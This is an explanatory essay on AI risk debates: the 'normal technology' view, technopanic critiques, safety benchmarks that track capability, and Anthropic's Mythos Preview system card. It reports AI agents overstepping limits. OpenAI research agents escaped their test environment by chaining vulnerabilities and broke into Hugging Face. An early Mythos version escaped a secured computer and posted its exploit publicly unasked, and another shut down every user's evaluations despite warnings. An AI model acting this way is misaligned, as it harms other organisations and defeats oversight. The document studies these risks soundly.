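Narayanan and Kapoor expect some harmful uses to get through, so they make resilience the centre of their policy. A resilient society can absorb a shock and keep working. It prepares through steps such as building early warning systems, requiring incident reports, protecting whistleblowers and helping defenders adopt AI. To guard against biological attacks, it would restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment, which also hinders terrorists who do not use AI.

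They contrast this with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI through policies such as export controls on chips, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They think such limits would be very hard to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. A society that relied on them would also be poorly protected if someone stole a model or found a cheaper way to train one. And if only a few companies could supply models, many products would share the same flaws, as many computers did in the 2000s when worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows.

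Some resilience measures would backfire if Yudkowsky and Soares were right. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open models and greater competition could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing those measures cautiously and preparing to change course. Their other proposals, including incident reporting and better defences, would help under either view.

### When harm should appear

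If this view is right, a jump in benchmark scores should lead to harm late and unevenly, and mainly where organisations deploy AI carelessly. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this shows very little about whether it could practise law. New York City, meanwhile, caused trouble by deploying an inadequately tested chatbot that told businesses to break the law. Because the view is about deployment, a disappointing model does little to support it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warn readers who were won over by GPT-5's disappointing launch that they may have misunderstood the thesis, which concerns what happens after a capability exists.

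A hypothetical example shows why slow diffusion could limit accidents. Suppose an industry performs a million tasks a year, and a new AI system makes a serious error once in every 1,000 tasks.

| How firms use the system | Tasks given to AI in a year | Error rate | Serious errors in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year, cautious start | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Tenth year, after gradual expansion | 500,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 |
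| First year, immediate expansion | 500,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 500 |

The first and third rows describe the same system, but firms that hand over half their work at once have 50 times as many errors. Cautious firms' errors still rise fivefold over the decade, long after the original gain in capability. Waiting helps only if firms use what they learn in the meantime to make the system more reliable. A full comparison would also subtract the errors people would have made on the same tasks.

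Serious harm that came soon after a new capability, and hit people who had never adopted the AI, would count against the view.

### Harm that does not wait for adoption

AI companies use their models internally long before customers do. According to OpenAI's account of a 2026 incident, the company began training several research models in May and June that it did not intend to release. One of them later powered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer had adopted that model, so slow diffusion did not prevent the break-in.

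A defender of the deployment view can answer that OpenAI had, in effect, deployed the model by giving it tools and weak supervision. Two security firms read the incident similarly. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* (2026) attributes it to governance, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) describes gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and missed warning signs. The controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend are meant to prevent these kinds of failure.

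This answer preserves the claim that controls matter, but it counts training and testing as part of "deployment," whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had contrasted them with deployment. If a model still under development can damage another company, the work inside laboratories directly affects risk. Capability also mattered. IANS notes that the agents chained several vulnerabilities to escape their testing environment. A model unable to do that would have stayed inside, however poor the monitoring.

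A related objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to limit accidents by deciding carefully what AI may do on their behalf, but Hugging Face never made such a decision about OpenAI's agents. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that downstream defences, such as better cybersecurity, protect against misaligned AI as well as human attackers. Epoch AI says the agents that probed its website in October 2026 reached no private data, so uninvited agents do not always succeed. Still, a potential victim can only make itself less vulnerable, because it cannot control how many agents other companies release.

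Attackers can adopt AI faster than the organisations they attack. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, protect patient data and retrain its staff, while a criminal can start at once and can often try again if most attempts fail. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker need not go through the slow process of organisational adoption. Slow diffusion supports their forecast about jobs, but for misuse they rely on the balance between attack and defence. That distinction qualifies Narayanan's general remark, in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), that many bottlenecks stand between rising capability and its impacts, "both good and bad".

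Their view has some historical support. For years, programmers have had free tools that search for software flaws on a scale no human could match. One kind, a fuzzer, feeds a program unusual inputs until something breaks. Attackers could use these tools too, but defenders benefited more because they had better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that earlier transitions were rougher. When computer worms first spread across the internet, attackers briefly had the advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

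The length of such a period matters a great deal. When the two sides have different chances, the earlier formula for a break-in becomes

*a(1 − d)*

where *a* is the attackers' chance of finding the flaw and *d* is the defenders' chance of repairing it first. Suppose both start at 20%, and a new model raises the attackers' figure to 50% while a hospital's stays the same. The chance of a break-in jumps from 16% to 40%, then falls to 25% once the hospital reaches 50% too. Slow adoption may prevent accidents inside the hospital, but it also prolongs the period in which attackers have the better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves name hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies as places at real risk.

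### What Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their 2026 essay in May as a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, whose *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) asked whether AI really is normal. By their account, Thompson agreed that AI's effects on jobs would be slow, but argued that its dangers emerge in ways even developers do not foresee, and that this justifies "extraordinary" regulation of what companies may sell.

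They answer that extraordinary measures are burdensome and tend to expand. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, an international inspectorate and sometimes military confrontation, even though bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and they estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. They also cite the American government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid those restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible.

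The May essay discusses Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using Mythos in cyber defence, though it does not name the model. Narayanan and Kapoor call such efforts important but insufficient. They accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

This is a small change. In 2025 they wrote that advances in finding software flaws tended to favour defenders, and that restricting these advances would be counterproductive unless the balance shifted. In 2026 they wrote that AI might upset the balance, at least for a time. They had also listed export controls on chips among the nonproliferation policies they opposed in 2025, but in 2026 they treated them as a modest measure on which reasonable people can disagree. They still rejected nonproliferation as the main defence.

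Their preferred alternative, resilience, has a practical weakness, which they acknowledge. It requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they think the American federal government is bad at all of this. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency requirements. A government that cannot protect its hospitals might still be able to delay a release, so resilience, though better in principle, may not be the better option in practice.

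Narayanan made a larger concession in a July keynote at a machine learning conference. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says the framework is correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In 2025 he and Kapoor had said their argument for slow impacts would hold even if progress in methods sped up arbitrarily. Narayanan still maintains that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. That may be true, but it does not address Greenblatt's worry about what an AI might do inside the company that built it.

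The keynote appeared shortly before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. In early September, *At a glance* included an August essay arguing that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research, but none of the main essays it listed was about the breach. Later that month, leaders of AI companies called for slower development. The May essay's reasoning implies that a slowdown of a few months would help if hospitals and other weak targets used the time to repair their systems, but that a longer one would achieve little unless it also covered developers of open-weight models.

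## The view that opposition to AI progress is reflexive resistance to technology

People who hold this view attribute alarm about AI to the way societies react to new technology in general, and they doubt that most opponents of AI progress are responding to evidence about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about how dangerous capable systems would be, but treat this as a dispute about AI.

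### The critique and its four claims

Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) is the best-known version of this view. Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in AI companies, argues that every important technology from electric lighting to the internet set off a moral panic, in which people persuaded one another that it would ruin society. He concedes that many new technologies did cause harm, but he argues that panic inflates legitimate concerns and makes serious problems harder to address.

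The policy analyst Adam Thierer examined how people argue from fear in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), with violent media and cybersecurity among his cases. He and two colleagues later applied the idea of a technopanic to AI in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024). They define a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a technology, and they call 2023 and early 2024 "banner years" for AI technopanics. An intense response to a real danger would also fit this definition, so the label doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

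The critique revived in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, publicly warning about extinction, and the heads of several AI companies backed slower development. Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, attributes calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to an aversion to risk and disruption found across the political spectrum. Lind (2026) makes the comparison to Covid in his title, *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*. In a column for PJ Media, John Stossel quotes Thierer and Alex Epstein, an author known for defending fossil fuels. Epstein argues that opponents of AI repeat the mistakes of the movement against fossil fuels by denying huge benefits, exaggerating the hazards and ignoring people's ability to solve them. His analogy will persuade only readers who already think the warnings about fossil fuels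 were exaggerated.

The critique combines four claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that past alarms about technology were mostly wrong. Andreessen notes that people have predicted mass unemployment since the mechanical loom, most recently over outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s, yet by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. The second is that opponents of AI ignore its benefits. Andreessen expects AI to give every child a patient tutor and every scientist an assistant. Epstein describes more ordinary gains, such as letting a teacher who spends half her time grading delegate that work.

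Andreessen also claims that fear of AI benefits incumbents, and compares the situation to the economists' story of "Baptists and bootleggers". During American Prohibition, Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, while bootleggers got rich because the ban removed their legal competitors. Andreessen argues that people who sincerely fear AI similarly lend credibility to chief executives who want rules that would keep out start-ups and open-source developers. He cites the American banking reform of 2010 as a precedent, after which the largest banks grew larger.

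Finally, he claims that delaying AI harms people. In a passage of *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* quoted by 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, Andreessen (2023) writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Thierer adds that if American companies slow down, he expects Chinese developers to take the lead and build censorship and surveillance into their systems.

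### The record of past alarms

Alarm about new technology recurs. The psychologist Amy Orben describes the pattern in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). In 1941 an American paediatrician concluded that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Later generations worried in much the same terms about television, video games and social media. In Orben's account, each cycle begins when the public becomes alarmed and politicians ask scientists to investigate. The scientists start almost from scratch, because earlier research concerned a different technology. Before they reach an answer, a newer technology arrives and the public starts worrying about that instead.

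She complains that nobody finds out in time whether the worry is justified. This supports Andreessen's claim that people keep panicking, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to worry.

In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), Calestous Juma, a Harvard scholar of innovation policy, covered nearly 600 years of disputes over innovations, from coffee to genetically modified crops. American dairy interests won taxes on margarine and rules about its colour. In 1942 the musicians' union stopped its members from making records because recordings threatened live work. Juma found that people resist most when they expect to lose soon while others benefit. Opponents often made absurd claims about the technology, but their fear of losing income or a way of life could be well founded.

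*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), is the most systematic attempt to count false alarms. It reviews 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms and concludes that only four were. A case counted only if a regulator had acted and later science established with "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the science was still unsettled for another third. Most of the rest were alarms that never led to regulation, or cases where critics had considered only one of several risks.

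The four genuine false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, the 1976 campaign to vaccinate all Americans against swine flu, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. Only saccharin and irradiation involved fear of a product or technology. In the other two, officials overreacted to a natural threat.

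The strict definition also excludes some of the most damaging alarms. A small 1998 study led many British parents to refuse the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine for fear of autism, though large studies later found no link. Hansen and Tickner leave this case out because no government restricted the vaccine. They also reject the long halt in building American nuclear plants, partly because regulators never formally ordered it and partly because high costs and radioactive waste deterred utilities too. Their count is therefore much less useful for estimating how often the public overreacts than how often regulators do.

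Each collection of cases largely fixes its answer in advance:

| Collection | Which cases it includes | What a reader will find |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimists Archive, which Andreessen cites | Old panics about technologies that people now accept | Alarms were foolish |
| European Environment Agency's first volume (2001) | Hazards that people had warned of and governments had ignored | Alarms were right |
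| Hansen and Tickner (2013) | Regulations that critics had called unnecessary | Few of the critics' examples hold up |

Alan Jacobs, a critic who annotated Andreessen's essay, asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a technology and, if so, where those people are in the Pessimists Archive. One could also ask where the false alarms are in the environment agency's work. The agency's editors invited industry representatives to submit examples for the 2001 volume, but judged none suitable.

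Choosing cases by their outcome can badly mislead a historian, as an invented example shows. Suppose people raise 100 alarms, of which 70 are false, 20 are right and lead to a remedy, and 10 are right but ignored. A historian who collects disasters will find only the 10 ignored alarms and conclude that alarms are always right. One who collects fears that never came true will find the 70 false alarms, and may add the 20 that led to a remedy, because the harm didn't happen in those cases either. Neither would discover that 30% of the alarms were right.

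When controls work, the original warning can look exaggerated, and acid rain is an example. A US federal research programme found that it had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests and might damage more if pollution did not fall, yet some critics list it as a scare. Warnings of human extinction raise a further problem, because nobody would survive to record that one had been right.

Even a poor record would not settle what to do. If an alarm has probability *p* of being right, and a precaution costing *C* would then prevent a loss *L*, the precaution is worth taking on average when

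*p × L > C*

If nine alarms in ten are false, a precaution is still worth taking when the loss it would prevent is more than ten times the burden it imposes. History can help estimate *p*, the probability that an alarm is true, though AI may differ in important ways from earlier technologies such as margarine. It provides little evidence about *L*, the size of the loss, for AI.

### GPT-2 and crying wolf

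The standard example of a false alarm within AI is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI first published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. By then, two young computer scientists had built their own copy, and OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

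Dean Ball recalls in his essay *2023* that he tried GPT-2 on some basic classification tasks for policy research, and it failed. By 2023, language models could do the same tasks easily.

OpenAI therefore seems to have overestimated the danger from GPT-2, but the episode is a weak argument against caution in general. OpenAI called the staged release an experiment and said it was unsure whether the decision was right. The delay lasted nine months and did the public very little harm. The lack of misuse is only modest evidence that the full model was harmless, since few people had been able to use it.

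The worry about where such models were heading has held up better. In 2024 OpenAI reported that groups linked to several countries had used its newer models for covert propaganda, although it found the campaigns had attracted few real readers. Dario Amodei, a co-author of the GPT-2 paper, now runs Anthropic, so its restrictions on Mythos invite comparison with 2019. One difference is that testers can check directly whether a model finds serious software flaws, while nobody in 2019 could run a comparable test of whether GPT-2 would spread misinformation across the internet on a large scale.

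Sceptics of AI danger have a forecasting record too. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander writes that Pinker, a psychologist, has doubted since GPT-2 that AI would become more intelligent than it already was, and that each new generation has proved him wrong. Pinker argues, as Alexander quotes him, that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep growing. He says any intelligent system solves only some problems and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, which is all his case requires.

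Pinker's argument is about AI, so it would be worth answering even if everyone who feared AI were calm. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) also distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, which leaves room for caution about particular systems. Andreessen similarly argues that AI has no goals because it is not alive. His argument is weaker, because the chess program Stockfish is not alive either and still plays to win.

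### Benefits and the cost of delay

Precaution can lead to deaths. Food irradiation kills dangerous microbes, so American regulators' reluctance to allow it probably caused some avoidable illness. An essay from the Hoover Institution gives the example of Peru, where officials short of money in the late 1980s cited a possible cancer risk from chlorine by-products as a reason to stop chlorinating much of the country's water. A cholera epidemic began in 1991. But Joel Tickner, who co-wrote the study of 88 alarms, and a colleague disputed this account in 2005, arguing that Peru's decayed water and sanitation systems were to blame, not precaution.

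H. Sterling Burnett argues in a scholarly case against the precautionary principle that it justifies action on a bare possibility of harm and so leads to arbitrary rules. Andreessen makes the same complaint about people who fear extinction, asking what evidence would refute them and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. These are fair questions, and some of the people he criticises have answers. Greenblatt, for instance, ties his guesses to how much AI speeds up AI research, which companies can measure.

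Whether delaying AI would save lives overall depends on how much danger the delay prevents. Suppose that a million people would die because a year's delay made better medicines arrive later. The world has about 8 billion people, so the delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Greenblatt's guesses at the danger are far above that figure, although he does not claim that a year's delay would remove it. Andreessen considers the danger imaginary, so he thinks the delay would cause deaths without preventing any. Calling it "murder" strengthens his case only if he is right about the probability of extinction.

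Some critics also acknowledge the benefits of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, admit that their proposed ban would have a downside. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 68% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Only about 15% of the invited researchers responded, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but hundreds of specialists in the survey expected large benefits and also took the danger seriously.

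### Motives and money

Partisan writers made the charge of self-interest forcefully in September 2026. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* accuses Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, of trying to form a cartel. It argues that small competitors could not afford to comply with the rules the two men want, so the leading companies would keep their lead.

This might be true and AI might still be dangerous. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, make this point about the company heads, who may be trying to fool the public about a technology that could also kill everyone. A motive does affect how much their testimony is worth. A warning is evidence of danger only if the speaker would be more likely to give it when the danger is real:

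*strength of the testimony = P(warning if danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)*

If a chief executive would issue the warning 90% of the time whether or not the danger is real, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the warning should not change listeners' estimate of the danger in either direction. If he would warn 90% of the time when the danger is real and 30% of the time when it is not, the warning triples the odds that the danger is real.

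Many of the people who warn about AI build it for a living, so they are hard to describe as averse to technology. Andreessen explains their warnings by quoting the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. He also tells readers to watch what the builders do, and Anthropic and OpenAI did keep releasing stronger models after their leaders had called for a slower pace. But a company might do that because it expects its rivals to continue regardless. An executive who is calmly planning a cartel is also not panicking, so the charges of self-interest and reflexive fear are hard to apply to the same person.

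Some of those who warn about AI have less to gain. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make current AI possible, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. Samrat X and Sharma report that he called a 10% chance of extinction "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody really knows how to estimate it. The cartel theory also fits some of the evidence poorly. Anthropic endorsed a 2025 California law on frontier models that puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it burdens Anthropic more than a start-up.

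Opponents of regulation also have interests. Jacobs points out that Andreessen gets richer the more AI succeeds. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a16z and OpenAI president Greg Brockman were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political network with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic, also an AI company, announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

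Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, tried to trace the source of online attacks on people who had warned about AI. He collected over 10,000 posts from Twitter (now X) and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling the effective altruism movement a "doomer cult". All nine spiked after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to a16z, Leading the Future, other political groups or the White House, though some prolific posters had no known link to the industry. Johnston searched for accounts that were already making these attacks, so he can't say what share of all scepticism about AI danger comes from the industry. Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, acknowledges that many well-funded organisations promote the opposite message. Readers can use his findings to decide which posts to distrust, but not to judge whether AI is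 dangerous.

### Testing for status quo bias

A fairer way to detect reflexive resistance is to ask opponents what they would think of a change in the other direction. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed this in *The Reversal Test* (2006), a paper about enhancing human intelligence. Someone who thinks it would be bad either to raise or to lower people's intelligence should explain why the present level is best. If they cannot, they probably favour it only because it is familiar.

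Applied to AI, the test is to ask people who oppose more capable models whether they would like less capable ones. Yudkowsky and Soares would leave existing chatbots alone and ban research towards more general AI. This preference for the present level would suggest bias if they gave no reason for it, but they argue that the danger is concentrated above that level. On the invented risk curve used earlier, moving down from level 5 to level 4 lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.09 percentage points, while moving up to level 6 raises it by 0.9 points. If the benefits of one level justify a risk of, say, 0.3 points, level 5 is the best place to stop. A person who objects that AI makes people intellectually lazy, but would never give up search engines, may find it harder to explain why the present level is best.

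The test also applies to people who oppose slowing AI down, who can be asked whether they would like it to go faster. Andreessen would, so he passes. Someone who thinks the current speed is about right has to explain why investors' enthusiasm and the supply of chips happened to produce the ideal pace. The test applies to rules as well. Andreessen would keep existing laws against hacking and terrorism but add almost none, on the grounds that every harmful use of AI anyone has proposed is already a crime. This argument is weaker for accidents, where nobody intends harm, and for attacks so destructive that prosecuting someone afterward would do little to make up for the damage.

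Bostrom and Ord accept that a change can be bad because of the transition, even if the result is good. Many people who want slower AI make this argument. They would welcome much more capable systems eventually but want time to make them safe, so showing that greater capability would be better does not answer their objection.

### Resistance as information

The social psychologist Martin Bauer, who edited *Resistance to New Technology* (1995), compares resistance to pain. Pain makes people stop, draws their attention to the injury and prompts them to do something differently. It can be out of proportion to the damage, and it seldom reveals the cause, but a person who felt no pain would be in trouble. Bauer argues that designers can likewise learn from resistance where their technology is going wrong.

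Dismissing an alarm about a technology can mean missing an improvement to it, as the case of bacon shows. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which protect cured meat from botulism, can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. Two critics later called the campaign against nitrites one of the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times. But Hansen and Tickner recount that in 1978 American regulators, instead of banning nitrites, required producers to use less of them and to add compounds related to vitamin C, which block the harmful reaction. Within a year of monitoring starting, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the harmful compounds, and cured meat still resisted botulism.

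Even the Luddites, whose name now means people who hate machines, had specific demands. They were English textile workers who smashed machinery between 1811 and 1816. In Nottinghamshire they often spared the stocking frames of employers who paid the customary rates, and broke those of employers who cut wages, hired untrained workers or made shoddy goods. The Luddites were worried about their own wages, and many skilled textile workers did become poorer, although Andreessen is right that mechanisation did not lead to permanent mass unemployment.

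Cristopher Moore and C. Brandon Ogbunu draw on this history in Undark's *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer* to argue that today's "AI Luddites" should demand ownership and control of AI instead of refusing to use it. They think refusal would leave vulnerable people without tools that the privileged already have, and less able to recognise what is wrong with those tools.

### Who opposes AI, and why

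Surveys suggest that people's views of AI depend on its purpose, whereas mostly reflexive opponents would tend to reject it for any use. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. Yet most wanted AI to play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, detecting financial crime and developing medicines. Most wanted it to have no role in advising people about their faith or judging whether two people could fall in love. Among people who saw high risks, the most common reason given was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships.

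Public concern about AI is quite different from the worries of Greenblatt or Yudkowsky. Someone who fears the loss of human skills might be alarmed by a cheap, perfectly obedient chatbot but not by a secret model that could automate AI research. Public concern is therefore poor evidence that more capable AI is dangerous by default, even when supporters of that view cite polls.

Pew had earlier compared the public with American AI experts it surveyed in 2024. The experts were far more positive than the public, and 47% of them were more excited than concerned about AI. But 56% worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than too much, almost the same share as among the public. For these experts at least, wanting more regulation did not come from a dislike of the technology.

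Both surveys predate the events of 2026. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research which suggests that the importance the public gives to AI rose more in one week of September than in the whole previous year. This jump fits Andreessen's idea of social contagion. It followed Coxon's thread, which received over 170 million views, although OpenAI had already admitted that its agents were behind the break-in at Hugging Face. One researcher's resignation was a simpler story than the break-in, but weaker evidence of danger.

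### Objections that the critique fits

The critique is strongest against objections that would stay the same whatever anyone learned about AI. For example, some opponents complain that data centres use too much water. Stossel puts data centres' share of American water use at 0.04% in 2024. A town in a dry region may still have good reason to refuse a data centre, but a national campaign to stop AI to save water would make little sense. People who continued the campaign after seeing the figure would probably have another reason for disliking AI.

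The view also fits people who predict permanent mass unemployment merely because machines are replacing workers. That reasoning has failed many times. A forecaster who expects it to hold this time needs to say what has changed, for instance that AI might learn the new jobs as quickly as people do. Other objections fail because they count only AI's harms, such as a case against medical AI that lists its mistakes but not those of doctors.

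Some refusals to accept AI only look reflexive. Moore and Ogbunu quote Jim Lee, the president of DC Comics, who promised in 2025 that the company would not support AI-generated stories or artwork, "Not now. Not ever". No improvement in the models would change his mind, but he was making a judgement about art and the people who create it rather than claiming that AI was dangerous, so evidence about risk is not relevant to it.

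The critique applies least to people who have said what would change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor have done this by making predictions about forecasting and persuasion. Greenblatt thought the misbehaviour he saw in current models would probably decrease within a year, and researchers can check whether it has.

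## Whether better behaviour offsets greater power

Anthropic's models have been misbehaving less by many of the company's measurements, as Greenblatt thought likely. But people give better-behaved models harder work and wider access, and a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. Risk falls only if behaviour improves faster than the growth in the models' use and in the harm from each failure.

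### Safety scores that track capability

In 2024 Ren and colleagues tested whether benchmarks labelled "safety" measured anything other than capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the benchmarks on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. If *B* is the table of scores and *PC₁* is the set of weights, the capabilities score of model *i* is

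*Capabilities score_i = (B · PC₁)_i*

This number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Ren and colleagues ranked the models by this number and by each safety benchmark, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed (Spearman's correlation). A correlation of 100% means identical rankings, and −100% means exactly opposite ones. They scored each benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model. A negative correlation therefore means that more capable models tended to do worse.

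| Safety benchmark | What a good score reflects | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good conversation, as judged by another model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that people prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
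| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A developer could therefore improve its MT-Bench score by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". They found that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability.

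The choice of formula can determine how closely a calibration benchmark tracks accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. One common measure, the Brier score, adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time with a stated confidence of 60%, while another is right 95% of the time with a stated confidence of 99%. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident, but the second gets a much better Brier score (about 0.05, compared with 0.24) because it makes fewer mistakes. Across the language models, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for rankings by Brier score and 20.1% for rankings by calibration error alone.

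A safety improvement is still useful when it correlates highly with capability. A model that stops repeating medical myths is safer for patients even if the only cause was more computation. Ren and colleagues accept that properties like this will probably keep improving as models do, and advise safety researchers to work on problems that scaling won't solve. They also suggest that what a model knows may differ from how it tends to behave. More capable models were better at recognising what was ethical, but they did not behave better in the adventure games and were more likely to flatter users.

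These correlations are based on models from 2024 and earlier. With 26 models, a correlation of about −30%, like the one for jailbreaks, is hard to distinguish from zero. Developers can train against flattery once they know about it, so the negative correlations do not show that capability itself causes bad behaviour.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues followed up in 2025 with *The MASK Benchmark*, which measures honesty separately from accuracy. They asked a model a neutral question to find out what it believed, then put it under pressure to lie, for instance by giving it a job in public relations, and checked whether it contradicted its earlier answer. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

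### The best-aligned model and the greatest risk

In April 2026, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, was the company's best-aligned model on essentially every measure, yet probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released.

Testers who tried to get Mythos Preview to help with misuse succeeded less than half as often as with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and deceptive behaviour also fell by more than half. In another test, models worked on a simulated task that was hard to finish without side effects, with little time and no human available to advise them. Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.3% of the time, less often than any earlier Claude model tested. It gave up too easily another 0.5% of the time, which Anthropic counted because a model could otherwise do well by attempting nothing.

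A second test used real coding sessions at Anthropic in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. Researchers rewound each session to just before that point and let Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each choose the next action. Mythos Preview was less destructive, though the size of the difference depended heavily on which model's sessions they used.

To explain why risk could still rise, Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide. The guide is more careful than a novice, but people hire experts for harder climbs in more remote places, so the guide's clients may be in greater danger. Similarly, Mythos Preview can do more harm if it misunderstands a request or acts on a bad motive, particularly because it is so good at breaking into computers. It often solves problems in ways an average user would not expect, which makes casual supervision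 harder. Because it usually works well, people also have reason to give it more autonomy and access and to supervise it less.

Greenblatt had predicted much of this, but Anthropic described actual cases. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to escape from a secured computer and message the researcher in charge. It succeeded, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. Another time, a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation, and it shut down every user's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful.

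Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. It is fairly confident that these versions were using unwanted means to finish assigned tasks and had no hidden goal. That is reassuring about the deliberate takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, but a model with no hidden goal can still destroy someone's work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that unauthorised users who obtained Mythos could cause a loss of control, even by accident.

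Both of Anthropic's claims can be true, as an example with invented figures shows. The newer model fails half as often as the older one, but people give it three times as much autonomous work, and each failure does twice the damage.

| Invented figures | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous tasks a year | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Chance of failure per task | 1% | 0.5% |
| Failures a year | 100 | 150 |
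| Harm per failure | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected harm a year | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Expected harm per task | $10 | $10 |

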